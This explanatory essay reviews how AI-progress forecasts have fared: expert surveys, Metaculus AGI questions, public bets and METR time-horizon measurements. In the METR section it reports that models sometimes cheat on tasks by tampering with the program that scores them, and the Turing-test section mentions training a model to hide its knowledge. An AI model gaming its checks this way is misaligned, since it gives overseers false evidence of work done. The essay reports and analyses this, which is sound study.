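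### Grading the milestones of 2016

Nobody can yet say whether 2047 or 2116 was the better forecast, but the surveys also asked about smaller achievements, and the forecast dates for some of those have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, covers 32 milestones, including folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Researchers expected 20 of them within ten years.

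In 2023 Alexander compared the researchers' median years with the years in which, in his judgement, AI had reached each milestone. He found it hard not to conclude that the forecasts had been "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later, while the history essay had come in 2023, as forecast. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds. AI had not yet beaten the best humans at it, though the researchers had been 90% sure that it would have by then.

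Alexander warned that dating each achievement was "hard and subjective", and two tables in his article conflict. One gives 2021 as the year AI learned to reconstruct a scene from video and 2022 as the year it learned to transcribe speech as well as a human. The other lists both as not yet achieved. Without these two achievements, the tally would be four early and six late.

The date of the grading also affected the result. All six early milestones had a median year of 2026, as did nine others that AI had not reached by 2023, including assembling any Lego set and beating the best human runners over five kilometres. A grader in 2023 could count a milestone due in 2026 as early but not yet as late. A grader at the end of 2026 would also have to rule on those nine, which could change the verdict in either direction. Researchers had also placed some milestones decades away, such as proving theorems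 fit for a top mathematics journal (2066). If AI achieved one of these in the 2020s, the error would be far larger than any that Alexander counted.

His verdict on the 2022 survey was much harsher. By his count, nine milestones arrived earlier than those researchers expected. None could have arrived late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and every median year in that survey was 2024 or later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% range, which is strong evidence that they were badly overconfident. They expected AI to reach World Series standard at poker in 2027, although his judges agreed that a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five other milestones about three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

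Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, and would choose the same number whenever someone asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later. As Dora's forecast showed, a forecaster can honestly push a date back when nothing has happened, but that doesn't justify a later date for a poker game that AI has already won. If Alexander is right, the researchers of 2016 did well partly because the usual guess of five to ten years happened to suit the period that followed.

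More recent assessments, such as Todd's review of his own 2025 projections, have also tended to find that forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Todd's conclusion makes it harder to assume that AI researchers' errors will cancel out, but it does not overturn Alexander's verdict on 2016, because Todd was judging forecasts made in the middle of the boom.

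## The Metaculus questions on general AI

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, leaves its questions open for years, lets forecasters revise their answers, and rules on the outcome. A survey collects its answers once, and nobody has to rule later on whether they were right. People often quote two Metaculus questions as forecasts of AGI, but the written rules for both describe something narrower than most readers would guess from the titles.

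### How Metaculus writes and settles a question

Any registered user can propose a question, and moderators edit it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to define their terms, plan for a data source that disappears, and apply the clairvoyance test, which SmartOrg also recommends. The guidelines strongly discourage changing a question after it opens, because people have already forecast on the old wording.

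Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. If nobody can establish what happened, they resolve it as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question's rules didn't cover them, they annul it. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. If a test or data source named in the rules no longer exists, the administrators try to replace it with one that serves the same purpose.

For date questions, each forecaster enters a probability distribution, and Metaculus combines the distributions and reports the median. This is a pooled median, whereas the LessWrong census reports a median of medians. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight. In the formula it has used, the nth-oldest forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n, so if 1,800 people have forecast, the newest 60 or so have half the weight.

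Metaculus has a good record on ordinary questions, but its Brier score depends on when forecasts are scored. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports 0.126 for forecasts scored over the whole life of each question. A reader of the post got 0.092 with the site's default setting, which scores forecasts at resolution. The AGI questions may be years from resolution, so 0.126 is the fairer comparison, though it comes mostly from questions that were open for much less time.

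### Four tests for "weakly general AI"

In January 2020, Anthony asked on Metaculus when a single AI system would pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy (*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*). The question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and in that version he explained that he wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks.

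| Requirement | Ability it seems meant to capture |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Conversation good enough for judges to mistake the system for a human |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande | Common sense, tested with sentences where only the meaning shows what a word refers to |
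| Reach the 75th percentile of human students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | School mathematics that the system has not memorised |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, from the screen alone | Learning an unfamiliar task from limited experience |

The system must also be "unified", a requirement meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it must be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers can settle the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen vote on it. The site's guidelines now tell question writers not to give themselves this power.

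OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, close to the required score, and 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, where 600 would have been enough. The obstacle on the SAT test is the limit on how many SAT exams the training data may include. One critic pointed out that today's leading models have very probably seen more than ten, and laboratories rarely disclose what they train on. Some later quotations of the rules leave out this limit, so Metaculus may have dropped it.

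The *Montezuma's Revenge* condition is harder to judge. AI systems have since learned unfamiliar games in newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, but no laboratory is known to have shown one general system meeting it together with the other three conditions. Laboratories have little reason to try, since the game is old and success would have no commercial value. People also disagree about what "unified" means. A critic argued that a company could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the Atari game, and that this would satisfy the wording because a single network did everything. Anyone who reads the word as requiring broad ability would reject such a system.

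### A Turing test that nobody holds any more

In a Turing test, judges converse with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that this test is the hardest of the four requirements because the judges can find a weakness and keep testing it.

The Loebner Prize was a chatbot competition. The 2018 finals had four rounds, and in each a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half of the four judges to win silver, and none ever did. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then stopped.

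*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes that even a perfect imitation would sometimes lose by chance. If all four judges can only guess, the program has a 50% chance of fooling each one and an 11/16 chance (about 69%) of fooling at least two, so it would fail almost a third of the time. A much worse program, with a 25% chance of fooling each judge, would still win silver in about 26% of contests. A single contest is therefore weak evidence either way, and the question needs to define "reliably pass" but doesn't.

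The requirement still applies even though the Loebner Prize has ended, because the rules require only a test "of the type" that would win it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), by contrast, depended on the medal itself being awarded. It opened in September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous a month later.

After reading old Loebner transcripts, in which judges had given the chatbots Winograd-style problems, administrators decided that a qualifying test must have adversarial questioning and reasonably well-informed judges. This probably rules out the best-known recent experiment, in which people took an AI for the human about 70% of the time after five minutes of conversation. *Large language models pass the Turing test*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, prompted an argument about that study. One reader conceded that AI had passed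 the test as Alan Turing defined it, but thought the stricter Metaculus version was much better evidence of AGI.

A separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, covers this requirement. The community forecast was 60% when the question closed pending resolution, and no outcome is known.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on one of the AGI questions, is that a judge can expose any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make chemical weapons, because it will respond with a stiff lecture. A system can also reveal itself by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, who built the 2018 bronze medallist, observed that most people would say they had no idea if asked for the population of Norway. Developers could train a model to hide its knowledge and avoid lecturing, but AI could be capable of passing for years before anyone wants to build a convincing impostor.

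### What "first general AI system" adds

The second question opened in August 2020 and has harder tests. At least some humans can pass each test, though a typical graduate may not. Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, copied the question so that its users could bet on the same event. Its copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, preserves the older text of the Metaculus rules.

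| Requirement | Ability it seems meant to capture |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Sustained conversation under expert questioning |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions | General robotic skill |
| Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject | Wide expertise |
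| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt | Programming |

This question also requires a unified system. It resolves through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by its author and two experts, whichever comes first. The Turing test and the model car each require only one success, which avoids the difficulty with "reliably".

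No robot is known to have built the Ferrari or an accepted equivalent, and nobody appears to have held a Turing test that would count. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers a similarly demanding test, and its median forecast in October 2025 was 10 May 2029.

The other two tests are public datasets that anyone with access to a model can run, but companies have mostly lost interest in doing so. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and that researchers had used GPT-4 to get 22% on APPS, but that most of the best models had no published result on either. Ånestrand guessed that o3 would exceed 50% on APPS, since GPT-4 had scored about the same on APPS as on SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, where o3 had reached 71.7%. One model's similar scores on two tests are weak evidence, and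 today's systems are far stronger than o3, so his estimate is little help in judging whether any of them would reach 90%.

Metaculus has also changed the MMLU requirement. Ånestrand quoted the 75% minimum for every subject in February 2025, but the copy that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored in March 2026 requires only the 90% average. Metaculus may have dropped the minimum because errors in the answer key could keep even a perfect system below 75% in a subject. The change made the question easier to satisfy, so forecasts from before and after it are not strictly about the same event.

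Critics disagree about whether the criteria in these questions come close to AGI. One objected that the tasks in both questions are short, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most office workers, whose jobs require them to keep projects going for weeks. The same critic noted that an AI could also automate all office work while the question stayed open for lack of a robot. Some readers suspect that many forecasters ignore the rules and enter the year when they expect AGI by their own definition, though nobody has measured how common this is.

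Neither question had resolved by 26 July 2026, when Metaculus still listed a current median for each. There is no known report of either resolving between then and December.

### How the medians moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had forecast, and later October 2042. A year after that, it was January 2026, with 747 forecasters. At another point, the median was 18 October 2025, and that day passed with the question still open.

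Stored copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), together with other dated records, give the recent history:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | Mid-2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
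| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

In the year to July 2026, the weaker question's median moved almost 16 months later, although AI systems improved a great deal on most measures. A year passing without the question resolving would alone have moved the median further than that, so the shift doesn't by itself indicate a loss of confidence.

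In July 2025, forecasters together gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. Suppose they spread their probability evenly between those dates. They would then have put about 36% of it on dates that had passed without the event by 26 July 2026. Under the rule for updating when nothing happens, the new median is the date when the original running total reaches (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 68%, which is in June 2029. A smoother curve gives May 2029. The actual median was eight to ten months earlier than these estimates. For the stronger question, the same rough calculation gives a delay of about two years in the median between August 2025 and July 2026, but the median moved by only three months.

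So the effect of waiting was mostly offset on the stronger question and partly offset on the weaker one. Forecasters may have responded to news of AI progress, as they should, or some may have failed to update old forecasts. Someone who gave AGI a high chance of arriving in early 2026 and never returned to the site still has that probability on dates that have passed, which makes the combined median too early. The weighting formula reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The published totals aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart, but the individual forecasts could be.

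Between October 2025 and July 2026, the weaker question's median moved ten months later while the stronger question's moved eight months earlier, so a general belief that AI was slowing down is unlikely to explain both changes. Another possible cause of the weaker question's delay is that forecasters realised nobody was going to organise a Loebner-style contest or an Atari trial. But the weaker question also had much more probability on the months that had just passed, so its median should have moved later by more as those months went by without the question resolving. Part of the stronger question's move may reflect the removal of the 75% minimum, if that happened in the same period.

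The weaker question also gained forecasters, from 1,663 in July 2025 to about 1,800 a year later. Since the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the weight, the newcomers could have moved the median without anyone else changing their mind. Metaculus does not publish a separate median for newcomers, so whether this happened is conjecture.

Metaculus lets users propose and vote on factors that might make an event happen earlier or later, but these factors do little to explain the forecasts. In October 2025, one of the most popular factors on the question about weakly general AI was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

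### Questions settled by an announcement or a judgement

A question about what a company says can be resolved from the news, which avoids the problem of tests that nobody runs. In 2025 Metaculus also asked whether a major AI laboratory would claim that year to have developed AGI, and Anthony's question page listed the community's estimate as 1% in late October. But a company's willingness to make that claim may depend on its contracts, its investors or its fear of regulation. It could claim AGI, or decline to, regardless of whether its system passes the Metaculus tests.

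The two older questions also depend partly on announcements, because a developer's credible statement that a system meets the criteria for all four tests can resolve them. A general claim about AGI would not be enough, but a company could resolve a question without a public contest by running the tests privately and publishing a convincing account.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used the event from the Metaculus question, but its resolution relied on judgement because the creator added that "industry experts" had to agree that the event had happened. One trader refused to bet, saying that such experts are biased and that the creator hadn't said who they were. Another bet against it because the criteria included *Montezuma's Revenge* and the word "unified".

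Resolving a question by judgement does help when the written rules would give a silly result. In Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI*, passing a hard Turing test is necessary but not sufficient, and the creator would disregard a test in which the judges spotted the AI because it was too clever or too fast. A Loebner judge would have marked that AI as a machine. However, traders must also predict the creator's opinions, and they depend on the creator staying. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and traders had to discuss which criteria to adopt instead.

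The suggested replacement was Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a high-quality Turing test. It refers traders to a Metaculus question by Barnett, whose timeline post prompted the 2022 argument, and to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In May 2026 the market's headline year was 2046, and an earlier copy gave 2034. A trader explained under the earlier copy that the headline year is a mean, so neither year can be compared directly with a Metaculus median.

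### Whether Metaculus can stand in for LessWrong

In December 2022, someone who wanted to know LessWrong's median could easily have looked up Metaculus instead, but no published figures show how many Metaculus forecasters use LessWrong. The two sites probably share many users. Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes and lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects, and Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. However, Metaculus forecasters can update their forecasts at any time and are eventually scored, while the LessWrong census collects one unscored answer, often from readers who never post.

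The dates do not match well either. The LessWrong census of December 2024 had a median of 2040 for the singularity, and two months later the median for Metaculus' stronger question was mid-2030. Substituting the Metaculus date for the census median would have made LessWrong's timelines look about ten years shorter. Mid-2030 is close to the 2030 that LessWrong users gave in 2023 for AI doing experts' intellectual tasks, but the LessWrong question required no robot and no Turing test, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

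Using Metaculus would also make the commenter's prediction of a clash look better than it was. The commenter could point out that October 2025, the old median for weakly general AI, had passed without the question resolving. That would count modestly against the Metaculus forecasters, who had put a 50% chance on the question resolving by then. It would show very little about LessWrong users, whose median year for a different event was 2042.5.

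## Bets and yearly surveys settled by benchmark results

The two Metaculus questions on general AI have stayed open partly because nobody has much reason to hold a Loebner-style contest or have a robot build a model Ferrari. People who want an answer sooner often bet on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that AI companies already test their systems on and publish scores for. Such a bet can end within months, but a benchmark score is a proxy for progress toward AGI, so two people can agree about who won and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

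### Barnett's bet against short timelines

In April 2022 a LessWrong user claimed that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven listed events would happen by a deadline. They gave takers a choice between 1 January 2026 at even odds and 1 January 2030 at 3:1 odds in their own favour.

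| Event | What Barnett thought of it a year later |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A laboratory trains one model with over 10^30 calculations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The trend at the time would easily have reached this |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
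| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the benchmark's checks |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than he had been told |
| A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Probably still a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in their lives |

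The resolution criteria were careful, but the choice of events was much less so. A video of a robot doing the dishes would count only if it came with a failure rate, and any dispute would be settled by emailing its creator. Barnett had relied on other people saying that the MATH benchmark was very hard. When a new model's score on it jumped in 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that some were simple enough for Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator. The previous record of 6.9% had come from GPT-2, already an old and small model.

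Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 version at $500 each, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. At those odds, Helm-Burger would profit on average only if the chance of two or more events was above 75%, and the authors would profit if it was lower. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought the odds made it worthwhile. If he gave himself a 40% chance of winning, for example, he could expect to gain 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300. So both sides could think the events would probably happen.

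One reader objected that the bet did not contradict the claim it was meant to answer, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance need not give two benchmark results a 75% chance. Barnett replied that the events fell so far short of AGI that anyone who took the 30% seriously should think them much more likely. He said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't drive or wash dishes. The user who had made the original claim, and had since retracted it, did not find this baffling. They had imagined an AI that was extremely good at writing software but hardly better than existing systems at understanding the physical world, so the robot and the car were bad proxies for their forecast.

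Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid. Barnett did not think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded because he expected to lose and did not want to win on a technicality. Later events support his decision. OpenAI reported 94.8% on MATH for its o1 model in 2024, and AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025. At one point, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version.

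After the concession, a reader told Barnett that he should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. He disagreed. His median for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He had already drawn this distinction soon after offering the bet, when he said he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. The result showed that he had misjudged the benchmarks, but it gave little evidence about the size of that gap.

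### Two forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also disagreed about the Olympiad. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve in sudden leaps, while Christiano expects steadier progress. They had struggled to find an early event on which their views differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gives an 8% chance that an AI wins gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gives at least 16%. They bet for credibility rather than money.

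In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour, so a bystander who had trusted the two equally should now be 67% confident in Yudkowsky's view. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the bystander should have been only 52% confident in Christiano's view.

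Yudkowsky won the bet, although he may have thought a gold medal unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the probability of a gold medal by 2025 at 8.6%, about the same as Christiano did, while superforecasters put it at only 2.3%. The likelihood ratio favoring Yudkowsky over the superforecasters is about 7. One result can't establish that AI advances in leaps, because someone who expected steady but very fast progress could also have predicted the medal.

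### How METR measures a time horizon

Each benchmark in Barnett's list had a maximum score, and AI systems came close to the maximum on several of them within a few years. METR's time horizon was meant to stay useful for longer. It measures the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The commenter in the 2022 argument could have used a measure like this to specify what they meant by a long attention span.

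METR has used three collections of tasks, called HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA, most of them in software and machine learning. They range from single actions that take a few seconds to research problems that take eight hours. METR times skilled people on the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. If L is a task's length and h is the system's horizon, the curve is

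chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^k)

The fitting procedure chooses h and k, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h, the chance is 50% whatever k is. For a system with a horizon of eight hours and a k of 1, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the AI completes it |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
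| 32 hours | 20% |

This system has an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability but only a two-hour horizon at 80%, so a bet has to specify the success rate. The system fails half of the eight-hour tasks, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work through an employee's day.

METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. The podcast hosts Seth and Andrey point out in *Are We There Yet?* that this rate would bring month-long projects within reach by the end of the decade. Forecasters now had a single number that covered old and new models, came from an outside organisation and could be extrapolated to human-sized jobs. Kokotajlo and his co-authors used it in *AI 2027*, and traders and survey organisers soon wrote questions about it.

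The measured time horizon depends on the kind of task and on who grades it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a trial on 18 real issues from two large software projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The AI often wrote working code that the maintainers could not use as it stood, because it lacked tests or was badly formatted. METR reviewed four submissions that had passed the automatic tests, and none was ready to use. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a far longer horizon on work that a computer can easily check, reaching years or even decades by the end of 2026. A forecaster who quotes METR's figure for office work in general assumes these differences don't matter much.

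### The bet that Claude Opus 4.6 settled

In spring 2025, Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematics of idealised intelligent agents, predicted on LessWrong that there would be no superhuman AI engineers before 2030. Kokotajlo asked him for a detailed scenario of the next few years, the same request he had made of critics in 2021. He also asked whether METR's time horizons would level off over the coming year or grow at least fourfold. Wyeth expected them to level off, and was more confident that they would not grow sixteenfold in two years.

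Kokotajlo and Wyeth had found a disagreement that would show up soon. Kokotajlo said his timelines would lengthen significantly if horizons fell behind the trend, and Wyeth said he would become very worried that AGI was near if they kept up. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this kind of agreement before the data come in, and the 2022 argument never produced one. The bet that followed seems to have been about whether the horizon would reach eight hours by 2027.

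Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Wyeth conceded, writing that he had expected for a couple of months to lose but that the score still surprised him. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people.

Wyeth now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though he still gave some weight to much later dates. He had already begun to change his mind in late 2025. By then he thought he had underestimated how far models could improve by reasoning in writing before they answer, and he was more convinced that AI companies could reliably turn money into better systems. He also suspected that optimism had stopped him from seeing those companies as competent. After the concession, he turned to research that might produce results sooner. He stressed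 that the METR score was not his only reason for changing his mind, or even his main one.

The same score did little to test the view of another LessWrong user, who had told Kokotajlo in 2025 that METR's trend could easily continue to eight hours. The user predicted that the ability would not transfer to real jobs, and that an AI given an engineer's desk and files still wouldn't reliably produce a day's work. Kokotajlo would have needed a different bet, judged by employers or maintainers, to test that prediction.

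### When the horizon became too long to measure

A horizon is easy to estimate when the system fails a good share of the longer tasks. When it completes most of the longest ones, the 50% point lies beyond all the data and the fitted curve has to supply it. Suppose that the longest tasks take 16 hours and that k is 1:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
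| 80% | 64 hours |
| 90% | 144 hours |
| 95% | 304 hours |

A few more successes or failures can change the estimate by hundreds of hours. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Cheating makes this worse, because an AI system can sometimes pass a task's automatic test without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that measures its results. *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* (2025), written by someone betting against METR's trend, asks why o3 looked mediocre on one of METR's charts and best on another. One reader suggested that o3 had cheated more often on the RE-Bench tasks, where METR gave it no credit for cheating.

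By June 2026 this had become a problem for the headline figure. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. As an example, a model that makes ten attempts at tasks of a given length might have four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 57% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. One reason to count cheats as failures is that an employer gets nothing useful from a faked result, but the model might have been able to do the task honestly, which supports the other two treatments.

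Anyone who had bet on a 24-hour horizon could now claim to have won or lost. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has 18 thresholds; 12 are above 16 hours, and some are only an hour apart. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass three of them if its horizon were 11.3 hours and all 18 if it were 71 hours.

Some people had anticipated this problem. The rules of Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* allowed the market to end without a result if METR stopped publishing a comparable figure. A trader on that market polled about a dozen METR staff on the end of 2026. Assuming METR would still be reporting something similar, they gave on average a 68% chance of a time horizon above 16 hours and a 29% chance of one above 32. They put the chance of an ambiguous outcome at about 40%. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that forecasts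 made in January 2026 already looked much too low a month later. The employee now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR's tasks could measure it.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR and the research organisation Epoch AI have built MirrorCode, a benchmark of large programming jobs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours, using $251 of computing. METR and Epoch AI estimate that it would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. A month falls within that range, so the result couldn't settle a bet on whether AI can do a month's work.

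Even when nobody disputes the marking, a score can depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both scores show very fast progress, since no frontier model had scored above 1% when the benchmark came out in March. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, but the higher one may be better evidence of what OpenAI's customers can get from the system. Anyone betting that AI would reach 90% in 2026 would have needed to specify which score counted.

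### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

A bet usually records two people's views about one event. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, opened the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a public survey with about a dozen questions on the coming year. AI Digest invited people to record their expectations so that everyone could make better sense of what followed. Epoch AI scored the answers after the year ended.

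Most of the 421 forecasters had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they were not a cross-section of AI experts. Of the 73% who reported any experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters put the chance that this would end extremely badly above 10%.

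| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
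| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, though the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have scored higher. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score because it would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would announce, as well as what AI could do.

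SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling, since it thought that no more than 10% of the problems were faulty. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 suggests that the models may have been as capable as forecasters expected but lost points to faulty tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%.

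The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, which gives an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

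The largest underestimate was for AI revenue, which was nearly double the forecast. This was partly because the survey quoted an old figure of $4.7 billion from August 2024, while the true rate by December was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the newer figure would have given only $19.2 billion. These forecasters probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else, but they still underestimated how much people would pay for AI. They also expected about three times as much public concern about AI as there was.

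People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, while Lifland's median at the time was around 2031. They differ mainly over how well a high score predicts an AI's ability to do real work, and accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

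The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been less accurate than AI Digest's volunteers were on most benchmarks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent scores suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026 with a question on how fast METR's time horizon is doubling. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses the same question, and its traders' median was at one point between 3.5 and 4 months. If METR replaces its tasks, the new ones count only if they are about as hard as the old ones at each length. Because the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol vary, whoever settles the question may have to make debatable choices.

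### A forecast about ability and a bet about jobs

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A reader replied that if AGI arrived by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year. The reader argued that since Alexander gave this a 25% chance, he should be willing to risk $1,000 to win $3,000.

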